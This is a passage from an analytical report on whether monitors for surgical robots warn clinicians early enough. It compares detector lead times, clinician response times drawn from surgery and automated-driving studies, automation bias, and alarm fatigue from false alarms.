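|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | Software recognised it | −57 ms | ±1,030 ms | 44% | 0.76 |
| Suturing | Perfect gesture boundaries | +53 ms | ±797 ms | 39% | 0.79 |
| Suturing | It did not use the gesture | +221 ms | ±1,047 ms | 35% | 0.72 |
| Block transfer | Software recognised it | −1,693 ms | ±5,670 ms | 28% | 0.88 |
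| Block transfer | It did not use the gesture | −457 ms | ±4,520 ms | 39% | 0.73 |

With the full system, more than half of the suturing errors and nearly three-quarters of the block transfer errors came without advance warning. Recognising the gesture made detection more accurate but also later, by about 0.3 seconds in suturing and 1.2 seconds in block transfer. Computation took only two or three milliseconds, so most of the added delay presumably arose because the first network needed data from part of a new gesture before it could recognise it. A monitor that adapts to each surgical step may therefore give a clinician less time to respond.

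The variation in lead times matters more than the average. If the suturing lead times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,030 milliseconds, about 15% of errors come with at least one second of warning, and only about 0.4% come with the 2.7 seconds that the surgeon and the arm needed in the bowel example. The curve is a rough approximation, but it predicts early detection in 48% of cases, close to the 44% in the results.

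Some of that early detection may also be less useful than it appears. The researchers labelled a whole gesture as erroneous if an error occurred anywhere in it, so the network could have learned which gestures usually go wrong and flagged them from the start, before any sign of a mistake. It was quickest to flag errors when the surgeon passed the needle from one hand to the other, with an average delay of less than a millisecond from the start of the gesture. But 79% of the test samples for this gesture were labelled erroneous, so a monitor that flagged every sample would have an F1 score of 0.88, only slightly below the system's 0.90. A separate measure suggests that the network did distinguish good transfers from bad ones, but the common error was an instrument out of view, which does not injure anyone by itself.

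The system took much longer to detect errors in the gesture most likely to damage tissue, pushing the needle through it. The average delay was 2.6 seconds from the start of the gesture.

The 2019 monitor warned 14.4 seconds before a dropped block, but its more sophisticated 2020 successor was 1.7 seconds late on a similar task. Different detection methods probably explain part of the difference. A simple limit triggers an alert as soon as a reading leaves its usual range, even if the block falls much later or not at all. A classifier triggers one only when the movement resembles the errors in its training data. The 2020 failures also included blocks that the robot did not release, which may show few signs until the gripper should have opened. Lead time therefore depends on the detector and the type of failure, so the 14.4-second figure cannot be generalized to other monitors.

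### Newer detectors

More recent papers on surgical errors often report how quickly the software computes an answer, which is different from how early the answer comes. Li and colleagues' 2022 monitor, which compares movements with recordings of normal ones, took about 2 milliseconds per answer in one version and 15 in another. But each answer covers 30 samples of movement, which take between one and two seconds to record, so a brief error could be over before the monitor has enough data to judge it. Li and colleagues did not measure lead time, and warned that adding software to recognise the gesture could cause further delay.

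Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026), in *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, combined video, instrument movements and written descriptions of likely errors. Their software takes about 36 milliseconds to judge a two-second window. They moved the window forward in steps of 1.2 seconds, so if an error starts just after one window ends, it may be 1.2 seconds before a window includes it. The computer is fast enough to check more often, which would shorten this delay. They also report no lead times. In an example from a real operation, the estimated probability of an error rose only after the first error had appeared, and it stayed too low to trigger a flag.

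Accuracy is another obstacle. The best F1 score was 0.76 on the bench-top recordings and 0.75 on videos of real operations. The version that scored 0.75 judged 62% of windows correctly. If the test videos had the same share of errors as the whole dataset, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 60% of the time. Roodabeh and colleagues consider F1 more informative because errors are in the minority, but a surgeon would still receive many wrong alerts. They also point out that two earlier video detectors cannot work during an operation, because one processes the complete video and the other uses later frames to judge earlier ones. High scores from such systems therefore don't show that a monitor can warn surgeons in advance.

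These detectors all learned from robots that people steered. The closest evidence on autonomous robots comes from Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. They trained control programs on human demonstrations and had them perform four tasks. Two tasks were in simulation, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post. The other two used a real da Vinci research robot to pull back artificial tissue and insert a shunt (a small tube).

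Huang and colleagues' monitor learned how the camera view normally changes over a few time steps, given the preceding images and the robot's commands. It then scores how unusual each new view is. They set the threshold for each task at the highest score in 19 successful runs. By the same reasoning as for the block-moving limits, a new successful run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding that threshold. The false alarm rate is much easier to control than with the 2019 method because a single score replaces 24 pairs of limits.

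With a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor detected 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in two of 80 successful runs. It detected only 46% of failures with a fixed camera farther away. The difference matters for surgery inside the abdomen, where the surgical team may have only an endoscope's view.

The average alert, counting those in simulated tasks, came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. On the real robot, the delay varied by type of failure, as the table shows for the wrist camera.

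| Task | Failure | Caught | Average delay after onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling back tissue | The gripper loses the tissue | 10 of 10 | 0.07 s |
| Pulling back tissue | The tissue is stuck and cannot move | 10 of 10 | 0.34 s |
| Pulling back tissue | Something displaces the tissue | 9 of 10 | 1.06 s |
| Pulling back tissue | A stray needle enters the scene | 10 of 10 | 1.18 s |
| Inserting a shunt | The instrument drifts sideways | 10 of 10 | 0.25 s |
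| Inserting a shunt | Something displaces the shunt | 10 of 10 | 0.93 s |
| Inserting a shunt | The shunt is misaligned | 8 of 10 | 1.58 s |
| Inserting a shunt | The camera image freezes | 9 of 10 | 1.70 s |

An alert that comes after onset can sometimes still prevent an injury. If the gripper is pulling on stuck tissue, the tension may take several seconds to become dangerous, so an alert after a third of a second could be early enough. But if the gripper loses its hold on the bowel, the failure is complete at once, and an alert 0.07 seconds later can only help the surgeon limit the consequences. Huang and colleagues did not measure how long after onset an injury would have followed, so their delays do not show whether *L* would be positive in a patient.

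They also tested a version of Thompson and colleagues' method, which checks for changes in how much several copies of a control program disagree. It caught 32% of failures, whereas the original caught 19 of 21 with its position threshold. The control programs and tasks differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a warning based on the robot's uncertainty may not transfer well from one system to another.

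Other developers use the robot's uncertainty to decide when it should hand over control. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated suturing robot that returns control to the surgeon when its networks disagree too much. A second safeguard keeps the robot's movements within set boundaries even if this detection fails. Research on robots outside medicine, which is indirect evidence here, faces the same problem with timing. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Sentinel, a monitor for robots with learned control programs, detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict them.

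### What ten catches out of ten can prove

The 2019 results include two perfect scores, but the numbers are too small to establish a low miss rate. Suppose a monitor misses a share *m* of all failures. If the failures are independent, the chance that it catches *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* for which this chance falls to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

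When a monitor catches ten failures out of ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 26%. For six out of six, it is about 39%. A monitor that misses one failure in four would therefore have a more than 5% chance of catching all ten sudden jumps. Researchers would need 299 catches in a row to show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because the formula treats every run as independent, while the researchers created the failures by altering a small set of recordings from five beginners. If those recordings happened to be easy to monitor, all the tests would have been easy too. The result with the wider margin is more conclusive. The monitor missed all ten jumps, so its true miss rate for jumps of this kind is at least 74% (again a one-sided 95% bound).

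In Huang and colleagues' larger test, the monitor missed 14 of 320 failures, which gives a narrower 95% interval for the miss rate, from 2.6% to 7.2%. The failures were of 20 types that the researchers had chosen or observed, and the range may not apply to other types.

The average lead times also don't show how many alerts came early enough to be useful. The table of 2019 results gives only the average for the ten jumps, which is 1.7 seconds. That would be the average if every jump had 1.7 seconds of warning, if five had 0.2 seconds and five had 3.2, or if nine had 0.5 seconds and one had 12.5. If the surgeon and the arm together need 2.7 seconds to respond, the alert would come in time for none of the jumps in the first case, five in the second and one in the third.

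To judge a monitor, a hospital would need to know the share of failures with a lead time of at least *R* + *S*, counting every missed failure as having no warning. Neither Virginia paper gives this figure. The average lead time over detected failures can rise when a monitor gets worse, because the failures it stops detecting may be the ones with the least warning.

### How far dropped blocks can stand in for injuries

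Yasar and colleagues argue that a dropped block could represent a dropped needle or piece of cancerous tissue, and that a sudden jump could injure an organ. The comparison is reasonable for the movement itself but weaker for timing. A block stays in a gripper until the jaws open far enough, but wet tissue can slip out while they are still closed. Tissue can also tear under a steady pull, with no change in the gripper's angle.

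The injected faults were also unusually easy to observe. The researchers altered the instrument's position and the gripper's angle, and the monitor checked the same two quantities. A fault that first appeared elsewhere, such as a change in force or a misidentified piece of tissue, might have produced no warning. Huang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this matters, because they tested their wrist-camera monitor on both induced failures and ones that the control programs produced by themselves. It caught 98.7% of the 230 induced failures but 87.8% of the 90 natural ones. Its miss rate was about nine times as high for natural failures, although the two groups also contained different types of failure.

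The lead times also depend partly on when Yasar and colleagues chose to start each fault and how long they made it last. If they forced the gripper open slightly at the start of a run and the block fell near the end, the lead time would be long. A real gripper might weaken just before it dropped something, leaving less time for a warning. The 14.4-second figure shows that a long warning is possible, but it is not an estimate of how long warnings would usually be in an operation.

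In one respect, the replayed runs resemble autonomous surgery more than operations steered by a surgeon do. A surgeon might see the gripper opening and correct it, whereas the replayed commands continued regardless, as an autonomous robot might if its software failed to detect the problem. But a control program such as SRT-H also responds to what its cameras show, so it might recover from a small fault before it led to a failure, or make the fault worse with the wrong correction.

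The largest gap in the Virginia experiments is that no clinician received an alert. Yasar and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not study responses to alerts. The experiments therefore measured *L* but not *R*, and they did not show that an alert prevented any dropped blocks.

### Slow faults and sudden ones

The lead time depends mostly on how quickly a fault develops. In the bowel example, it was 2.7 seconds because the pull grew by only 1 newton per second. If the instrument catches on something and the pull grows by 10 newtons per second, the lead time is 0.27 seconds. Yee and colleagues' robot arm takes about 0.7 seconds to slow down, so even an instant response would come too late.

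If the Raven II slowed down at the same rate as that arm, stopping it would take 0.7 of the 1.7 seconds of warning for the average sudden jump in 2019. The clinician would have one second to notice the alert, understand it and act. For the average dropped block, the clinician would have 13.7 seconds, or 10.7 with the wider margin. That is probably enough time for an attentive surgeon to tighten the grip, but it may not be for one who is busy with another instrument.

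The faults most likely to leave several seconds to respond are therefore a gripper that gradually opens, a poor grip that still holds, and a pull that builds up slowly. An alert about any of these could plausibly prevent harm. A jump of the arm, a collision or a sudden loss of grip on tissue leaves almost no time, so prevention would usually have to come from the robot itself or from limits that keep it away from danger.

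However, some sudden failures begin slowly. A needle may sit badly in the gripper for some time before it falls. In Huang and colleagues' simulated tasks, the wrist-camera monitor caught 38 of 40 failures in which the robot held a needle or ring insecurely. A monitor that flags an insecure grip as a constraint violation may warn earlier than one that detects falling needles, but it will also raise more false alarms, because some insecure grips hold until the end of the task.

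## How long clinicians take to respond

A clinician could use 1.7 seconds of warning before a sudden jump, or 14.4 seconds before a dropped block, only if their response time *R* were short enough. *R* has four parts. In the bowel example, the surgeon hears the tone (noticing), realises that the gripper is pulling too hard (understanding), chooses between slackening the pull and stopping the robot (deciding), and finds and uses the control (acting).

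The first two parts depend on what psychologists call situation awareness. *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology* divides it into perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen to them next. A surgeon who has been looking elsewhere when the tone sounds must acquire this awareness while the tissue stretches, whereas one who has followed the robot closely already has most of it.

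Researchers rarely time the four parts separately. Some start timing at a warning and others when someone decides to act, and they stop anywhere from the first touch of a control to the end of a repair. This is one reason published times range from under a second to many minutes.

### Times from the operating room

Few studies have measured how fast surgeons react to an alert or an unexpected robot movement. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mini-review on Human-centered Assurance in Robot-assisted Orthopedics and Neurosurgery* that comparatively little thought has gone into how surgeons can maintain oversight of increasingly autonomous systems.

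Interviews give a rough idea of how quickly people need to respond. Two surgeons quoted in *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* said that they must respond to bleeding within seconds. One described moving a robotic instrument straight to the bleeding point and holding it there. An operator of underwater robots thought that anyone who needed to stop an automated procedure would have about two or three seconds to press the emergency stop. Actual response times may differ from these estimates.

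The most detailed surgical timings come from simulated emergencies. In *Emergent robotic surgery conversions*, six operating room teams began a robotic lung operation on a manikin fitted with a pig's heart and lungs. The surgeon deliberately cut the pulmonary artery, and the team had to convert to open surgery. Two teams had no special training, two had practised in a simulation centre, and two had attended an hour-long class with video clips.

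| Interval | Untrained | After simulation | After video class | Range, all six teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to convert, until the surgeon is at the bedside | 132 s | 159 s | 106 s | 90–193 s |
| First instrument removed, until the last is out | 161 s | 248 s | 239 s | 89–266 s |
| Order to undock, until all robot arms are stowed | 130 s | 49 s | 35 s | 31–214 s |

Reaching the bedside took at least a minute and a half, which includes only the time spent acting. Timing started when the team decided to convert, and the surgeon had caused the injury, so the team didn't have to notice a problem or work out what it was. The differences between the groups are too uncertain to show that training saved time. For example, the untrained teams' average undocking time comes from two times, 46 and 214 seconds.

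However, the surgeon can often do something effective before the team converts to open surgery. As the interviewed surgeon described, a surgeon at the console can press on a bleeding artery with an instrument in a few seconds, and the team can convert while someone keeps up the pressure. One of the untrained teams failed to maintain pressure while removing the instruments. An alert can help within seconds if the surgeon can use the robot to fix the problem. If the only remedy is open surgery, even 14.4 seconds of warning covers only a small part of the time needed.

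Practice may shorten the time clinicians take to act. *Design and Implementation of an Emergency Undocking Curriculum for Robotic Surgery* reports that participants undocked the robot 40 seconds faster in a later simulation than in their first, and estimated blood loss was 500 millilitres lower. The same people repeated the exercise, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing what to expect.

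A checklist could help with understanding and deciding. *Robotic Malfunction Checklist* (Desir, Gopal and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 31 surgeons and trainees dealt with simulated errors on a da Vinci Xi. One group used a checklist covering the robot's most frequent malfunctions, and the other used its usual methods. The checklist group resolved the third error 43% faster and reported a lower workload on most measures. The trial timed the whole repair, so the result doesn't show a 43% cut in *R*. A checklist also takes time to read, so it suits a robot that has already stopped better than one that is pulling on tissue.

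Real repairs are slow. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci* describes a comparison in which Medtronic's Hugo robot had 20 malfunctions and the da Vinci had four, and half took more than five minutes to resolve. A checklist that shortened a five-minute repair by 43% would still leave almost three minutes. *Prospective Comparative Cohort Study of the Initial Learning Curve of HugoTM RAS* reports three faults in 50 hernia repairs with Hugo. None harmed a patient, but one required a 25-minute reboot. *Robot-Assisted Surgery Requiring an Intraoperative Transition to Laparoscopic Surgery* (Kizaki, Samejima and colleagues, 2026) describes a sudden shutdown that forced the team to finish with hand-held keyhole instruments. The hospital found 53 malfunctions in 678 robotic operations. A robot that stops usually leaves time for a slow response, but it is harder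 for an alert to prevent harm when the robot keeps moving.

### Takeover times in automated driving

Automated driving provides far more data on that case, but the evidence is indirect. Some cars drive themselves under limited conditions and signal the driver to take over when they reach those limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeover requests. It defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. The interval covers all four parts of the response, but it is a low estimate of *R* because it ends at the first input, even if that input achieves nothing.

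Liang and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers in real cars, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were probably quicker because they were watching for trouble, whereas drivers in many simulator studies have something else to do.

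Averages also don't show how slow the slowest responses are. Takeover times usually have a long upper tail, with a minority of drivers needing much longer than the rest. In one experiment, the median was 3.5 seconds, but individual times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds.

A complex situation can delay a response more than a mild distraction does. In one of the experiments in the review, young drivers' average response time rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. Talking leaves drivers' eyes on the road, and more absorbing tasks tend to cause longer delays. In light traffic with no urgent danger, drivers who were reading took an average of 3.61 seconds if they were young and 4.33 if they were older.

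These experiments all gave the driver a clear request. Distraction may cause more harm when nothing prompts the driver to look. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) reports that in the vehicle inspection company's study with Dresden University of Technology, a secondary task made it harder for drivers to detect the system's errors.

How quickly drivers respond also depends on how much time they have. Researchers call this the time budget, and it corresponds to the lead time *L*. In one experiment, the average takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a budget of 3 seconds, 2.98 with 7, 3.47 with 11 and 3.08 with 15. *R* therefore depends partly on *L*, and a response time measured under relaxed conditions will overestimate the response time in an emergency.

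Drivers with little time respond faster, but Liang and colleagues report that they tend to overreact and perform worse. After their experiments, researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, on average 6 seconds longer than the takeover time itself. Drivers need the extra seconds to finish the manoeuvre safely. If the budget is very long, a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake the early request for a false alarm. A surgeon could make the same mistake when a tone sounds 14 seconds before a block falls, while the grip still looks secure.

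Like drivers, surgeons probably vary widely in how quickly they respond, take longer in complicated situations, and make more mistakes when hurried. Drivers' actual response times are less likely to apply to surgeons. A driver sits facing the road, within reach of one wheel and one brake, and slowing down is usually a sensible first move. A surgeon may have to work out which of several robotic arms is at fault, and stopping it may not help. If a gripper has pulled the bowel too tight, freezing the arm will keep the bowel under tension.

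On the other hand, surgeons have years of training and a magnified view of the tissue, and they don't usually read or make phone calls while a robot is working. Drivers in a simulator also know that a crash won't hurt anyone. Some differences between driving and surgery would make surgeons respond faster and others would make them respond more slowly, so the driving figures can suggest a plausible range for *R* in surgery but not a specific value.

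### Why supervising slows the response

Unlike a surgeon who steers an instrument, a supervisor has to infer from the robot's movements what it is doing and why. Thompson and colleagues point out that a person who decides when to intervene must watch continuously and predict the robot's next action. Their alternative, a robot that requests help, reduces this burden. But it also allows the surgeon's attention to drift between requests, so when a request arrives, the surgeon may know less about what the robot was doing.

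Even surgeons who steer every movement can lose track of the room around them. Keenan and colleagues place the console 2 to 5 metres from the patient, and *How Does Robotic-Assisted Surgery Change OR Safety Culture?* (Clanahan and Awad, 2023) describes surgeons there as isolated from the usual sights and sounds of an operation. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, surgeons can become so immersed in the console that they block out everything else, which commonly leads to collisions between robot arms. In the international survey *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective*, 49 of 152 respondents (32%) agreed that robotic surgery had harmed situational awareness during operations. Respondents with more robotic experience were less likely to agree.

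How long a surgeon takes to respond to an alert can depend on where the problem is. The surgeon can use the camera view to check an alert about the gripper's pull. But the surgeon can't see two arms colliding outside the patient, so a colleague at the bedside may have to describe the collision. This extra step allows for miscommunication. *Miscommunication associated with flow disruptions in the robotic operating room* (Simonson, Corpin and Steele, 2025) reports that miscommunication occurred up to three times an hour in the 75 robotic operations observed.

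Surgeons also take longer to respond when their hands are busy. In the bowel example, the surgeon is already operating another instrument, perhaps with its blades around a vessel, and has to make that instrument safe before dealing with the gripper. If the gripper's controls are across the room, walking to them could use up most of the 14.4 seconds.

People can also miss what is in plain view when their attention is on something else, which is called inattentional blindness. The anaesthesiology paper found it among anaesthetists planning care for five simulated patients, and suggests that it is more common than doctors think. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* warns that augmented reality displays may make surgeons less likely to notice unexpected events. It found no consistent benefit from experience, with experts noticing more in some studies and novices in others. A supervising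 surgeon may therefore fail to see a slipping grip on the screen. This is a good reason to have an alert, but the surgeon could miss a purely visual one in the same way.

Experience can even make people slower to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people with different levels of experience watched a mobile robot and decided when to step in. Novices acted on obvious signs, such as the robot stalling near a wall, while experienced operators gave it more time to recover on its own. The study did not involve surgery, but surgeons could wait for the same reason when supervising a robot such as SRT-H, which often corrects its own mistakes. Waiting is sensible if the robot recovers, but otherwise the surgeon loses part of the lead time.

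### Accepting what the system suggests

Clinicians can respond quickly and still be wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system does or suggests even when it is mistaken. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) summarises an experiment by Morais, Godbole and colleagues that tested for this bias in robotic surgery. They showed 19 surgeons still images from 20 points in robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays that appeared to be AI suggestions for where to cut. The researchers had made the overlays themselves, and some were wrong on purpose.

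The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 incorrect suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones, a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap would be zero for a surgeon who accepted everything and 100 points for one who judged perfectly, so these surgeons could tell good suggestions from bad ones, but only weakly. Their overall accuracy of 65.4% implies about 160 correct suggestions, which gives a 95% interval for the gap of about 3 to 29 points. The interval would be wider if it accounted for each surgeon judging many images.

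The experiment tested the surgeons' judgement rather than their speed. They looked at still images, with no moving robot or bleeding patient, so the experiment provides no value for *R*. It is more relevant when a surgeon approves each step before the robot carries it out. The result suggests that this approval is a weak safeguard against a robot that proposes to cut the wrong duct.

Radiologists have shown a stronger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 of them read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Clinicians might come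 to trust a robot in the same way after it has worked well for months.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found much less automation bias among pathologists, at about 7%, but it used a narrower definition that counted only errors unlikely to occur without the AI. The pathologists had also made their own assessments first, and were reluctant to change them even when the AI was right. Asking surgeons to mark the cut before they see the robot's proposal might therefore reduce the bias, but it could also lead them to reject good proposals. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but there may have been too few cases to detect a difference.

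An alert is meant to counter automation bias by giving the surgeon a reason to doubt the robot. The bias is more dangerous when the monitor misses a failure and sends no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people in aviation and monitoring tasks overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels and were less likely to correct the wrong ones if doing so took extra effort. Taking over from a surgical robot requires much more effort than changing a label.

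### The chance of responding in time

Because response times vary, the condition *L* ≥ *R* + *S* gives a probability for each alert. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve, has the long upper tail seen in drivers. If the median response time is *m* and the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, the chance of responding in time is

*P* = Φ( ln((*L* − *S*)/*m*) / σ )

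Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. If the robot's stopping time *S* is longer than the lead time, the chance is zero.

A median of 2.5 seconds and a σ of 0.5 are a reasonable starting point. With that σ, the drivers' average of 2.72 seconds corresponds to a median of 2.4 seconds. The averages and standard deviations that Liang and colleagues list for 28 groups of drivers imply σ values between 0.26 and 0.56. The table also uses the median of 3.5 seconds from the experiment described above, and Yee and colleagues' figure of about 0.7 seconds for their arm to lose most of its speed.

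| Lead time | Median 2.5 s, instant stop | Median 2.5 s, 0.7 s to stop | Median 3.5 s, instant stop | Median 3.5 s, 0.7 s to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 s (average sudden jump) | 22% | 3% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 2.7 s (bowel example) | 56% | 33% | 30% | 13% |
| 5 s | 92% | 86% | 76% | 66% |
| 14.4 s (average dropped block) | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The robot's stopping time makes a large difference when the warning is short. For a sudden jump, including it cuts the chance of stopping the robot in time from 22% to 3%, using the shorter median response time. With a warning of 14.4 seconds, it hardly changes the chance.

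People respond faster when they have less time, so the lowest figures may be too pessimistic. Drivers who had 3 seconds to respond took an average of 2.07 seconds, which corresponds to a median of about 1.8 seconds. With that median, the chance of averting a sudden jump is still only 11% after including the stopping time. Alerts would therefore fail to avert most sudden jumps under any of these assumptions.

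The spread of lead times also matters. In the earlier example, five jumps had 0.2 seconds of warning and five had 3.2. With the longer median and the stopping time included, the chance would be zero for the first five and 25% for the others. Overall it would be about 13%, some twenty times the 0.6% in the table for the same average lead time.

A designer can also calculate how much warning is enough. If the median response time is 3.5 seconds and the robot takes 0.7 seconds to stop, the lead time must be at least 8.7 seconds for 95% of responses to come in time. In the bowel example, only 5 seconds pass between the first tension and the tear, so even an alert at the start of the pull would come in time for only 66% of responses. No force limit could raise this to 95%, so the robot would have to pull more slowly or release the tension by itself.

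All these figures assume that the surgeon is at the controls and responds to every alert. If the surgeon dismisses one alert in five as another false alarm, the 66% falls to 53%.

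## False alarms and alarm fatigue

A surgeon who has checked many alerts and found nothing wrong may respond to later ones more slowly, more weakly or not at all, even when an alert is correct. Hospital staff and regulators call this alarm fatigue. Surgical robots could lead to it because, when failures are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor gives far more false alarms than true alerts.

### Precision when failures are rare

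Precision, the share of alerts that are true, depends on three rates. Let *p* be the share of subtasks that end in failure, *d* the share of those failures that the monitor detects, and *a* the false alarm rate, which is the share of trouble-free subtasks in which the monitor sounds anyway. Then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Suppose one subtask in 1,000 fails and the monitor detects every failure. Over 1,000 subtasks it gives one true alert. With a false alarm rate of 70%, it also sounds in about 699 of the other 999 subtasks, so only 1 alert in 700 is true. With a rate of 10%, it gives about 100 false alarms, and 1 alert in 101 is true. (Yasar and colleagues' 2019 monitor had false alarm rates between 10% and 70% at the settings that caught any failures.)

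If each of the 17 steps SRT-H performed counts as a subtask, a monitor with a 10% false alarm rate would give 1.7 false alarms per operation and a true alert about once in 59 operations. A surgeon supervising two of these operations a week would wait about seven months for the first true alert. With a 70% false alarm rate, the surgeon would hear about 12 false alarms per operation.

Laboratory tests understate this problem because failures are common in them. Thompson and colleagues' position threshold reached 83% precision in trials where about half the attempts needed help. If only one attempt in 1,000 failed, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, only 1 in 233 requests for help would be necessary. Huang and colleagues' wrist-camera monitor, which had a false alarm rate of 2.5%, would do better at that failure rate, with 1 true alert in 27.

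A monitor that catches every failure needs a false alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its alerts to be true. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor is that good, researchers would need about 3,000 trouble-free subtasks in a row without a false alarm. None of the surgical robot experiments described above included close to that many. The failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the share of alerts that are true depends heavily on it. If 1 subtask in 100 failed, the monitor with the 10% false alarm rate would be right once in 11 alerts.

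### What moving the threshold changes

A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but this shortens the lead time. The table shows this trade-off for the bowel example, using the same tearing force, rate of pull and stopping time as before and a median response time of 2.5 seconds. It also uses two more invented assumptions, that one retraction in 1,000 fails and that the highest pull in harmless retractions follows a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 newtons and a standard deviation of 0.5 newtons.

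| Alert sounds at | Lead time | Chance of responding in time | False alarm rate | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 N | 2.0 s | 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 2.3 |
| 2.5 N | 2.5 s | 26% | 2.3% | 1 in 24 |
| 2.0 N | 3.0 s | 43% | 16% | 1 in 160 |
| 1.5 N | 3.5 s | 59% | 50% | 1 in 500 |
| 1.0 N | 4.0 s | 71% | 84% | 1 in 840 |

No threshold in the table is satisfactory. Alerts at the highest threshold are believable but usually come too late. The lowest threshold leaves enough time for most responses, but it triggers an alert in 84% of harmless retractions.

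In this example the monitor detects every failure, because the pull must pass the threshold before it reaches 5 newtons. Other monitors miss failures altogether when the threshold rises, as the 2019 monitor did with sudden jumps.

Hospitals face the same choice with patient monitors. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) summarises a randomised trial in a recovery room, where patients wake after surgery. One group's monitors sounded when blood oxygen fell below the standard 90%, and the other group's below 85%. The lower limit produced 61% fewer alarms, but 6% of patients had a true shortage of oxygen lasting more than a minute, compared with 2% at the standard limit. The trial's data also suggested that delaying each alarm by 15 seconds would have reduced alarms about as much, but would have slowed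 detection of sudden, severe drops. A 15-second delay would be too long for a robot's monitor if the tissue tears in three seconds.

Manufacturers usually accept false alarms. Schmid, Goepfert and Reuter write in their review *Patient monitoring alarms in the ICU and in the operating room* that a missed alarm in a life-threatening situation is unacceptable because the patient may die. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers deliberately choose settings with low specificity, so the monitor often sounds when nothing is wrong.

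This policy makes sense as long as people keep checking. Suppose a check takes the surgeon 5 seconds and a tear takes an hour to repair. If every check of a true alert prevented a tear, checking would save time overall as long as more than 1 alert in 720 was true. If only a third of the checks came in time, more than about 1 in 240 would have to be true. An alert that is right once in 101 times is therefore worth checking just for the time saved, without counting the injury to the patient. But a surgeon might stop checking after the first hundred false alarms. Most of the evidence on this comes from hospital wards.

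### Hospital alarms that need no action

Patient monitors sound an alarm when a vital sign such as heart rate or blood oxygen passes a limit, much like a robot's fixed-limit monitor. Evidence from them is indirect, because they measure the patient rather than a robot, and most of the people who respond are nurses with several patients. Researchers call an alarm invalid if its reading is wrong, and nonactionable if nobody needed to act on it, whether or not the reading was correct. A nonactionable alarm is the closer match to a robot's false alarm.

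Drew, Harris and colleagues (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014) recorded every alarm from the 77 beds of five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurses with research training checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% false. Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

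*An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that alarm accuracy in the same data ranged from 3.3% for one kind of slow heart rhythm to 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping. A robot's overall false alarm rate could likewise hide the fact that one type of alert is accurate when several others are not.

Paine and colleagues reviewed 24 observational studies and found that between under 1% and 36% of alarms needed action.

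| Setting | Alarms that needed action |
|---|---|
| Adult intensive care | Under 1% to 26% |
| Adult wards | 20% to 36% |
| Recovery unit, adults and children | 17% |
| Children's intensive care | 3% to 13% |
| Children's ward | 1% |

The studies defined a necessary action differently, and often only one person judged whether action was needed, so the differences between settings are uncertain. But even by the highest figure, nearly two in three alarms needed no action.

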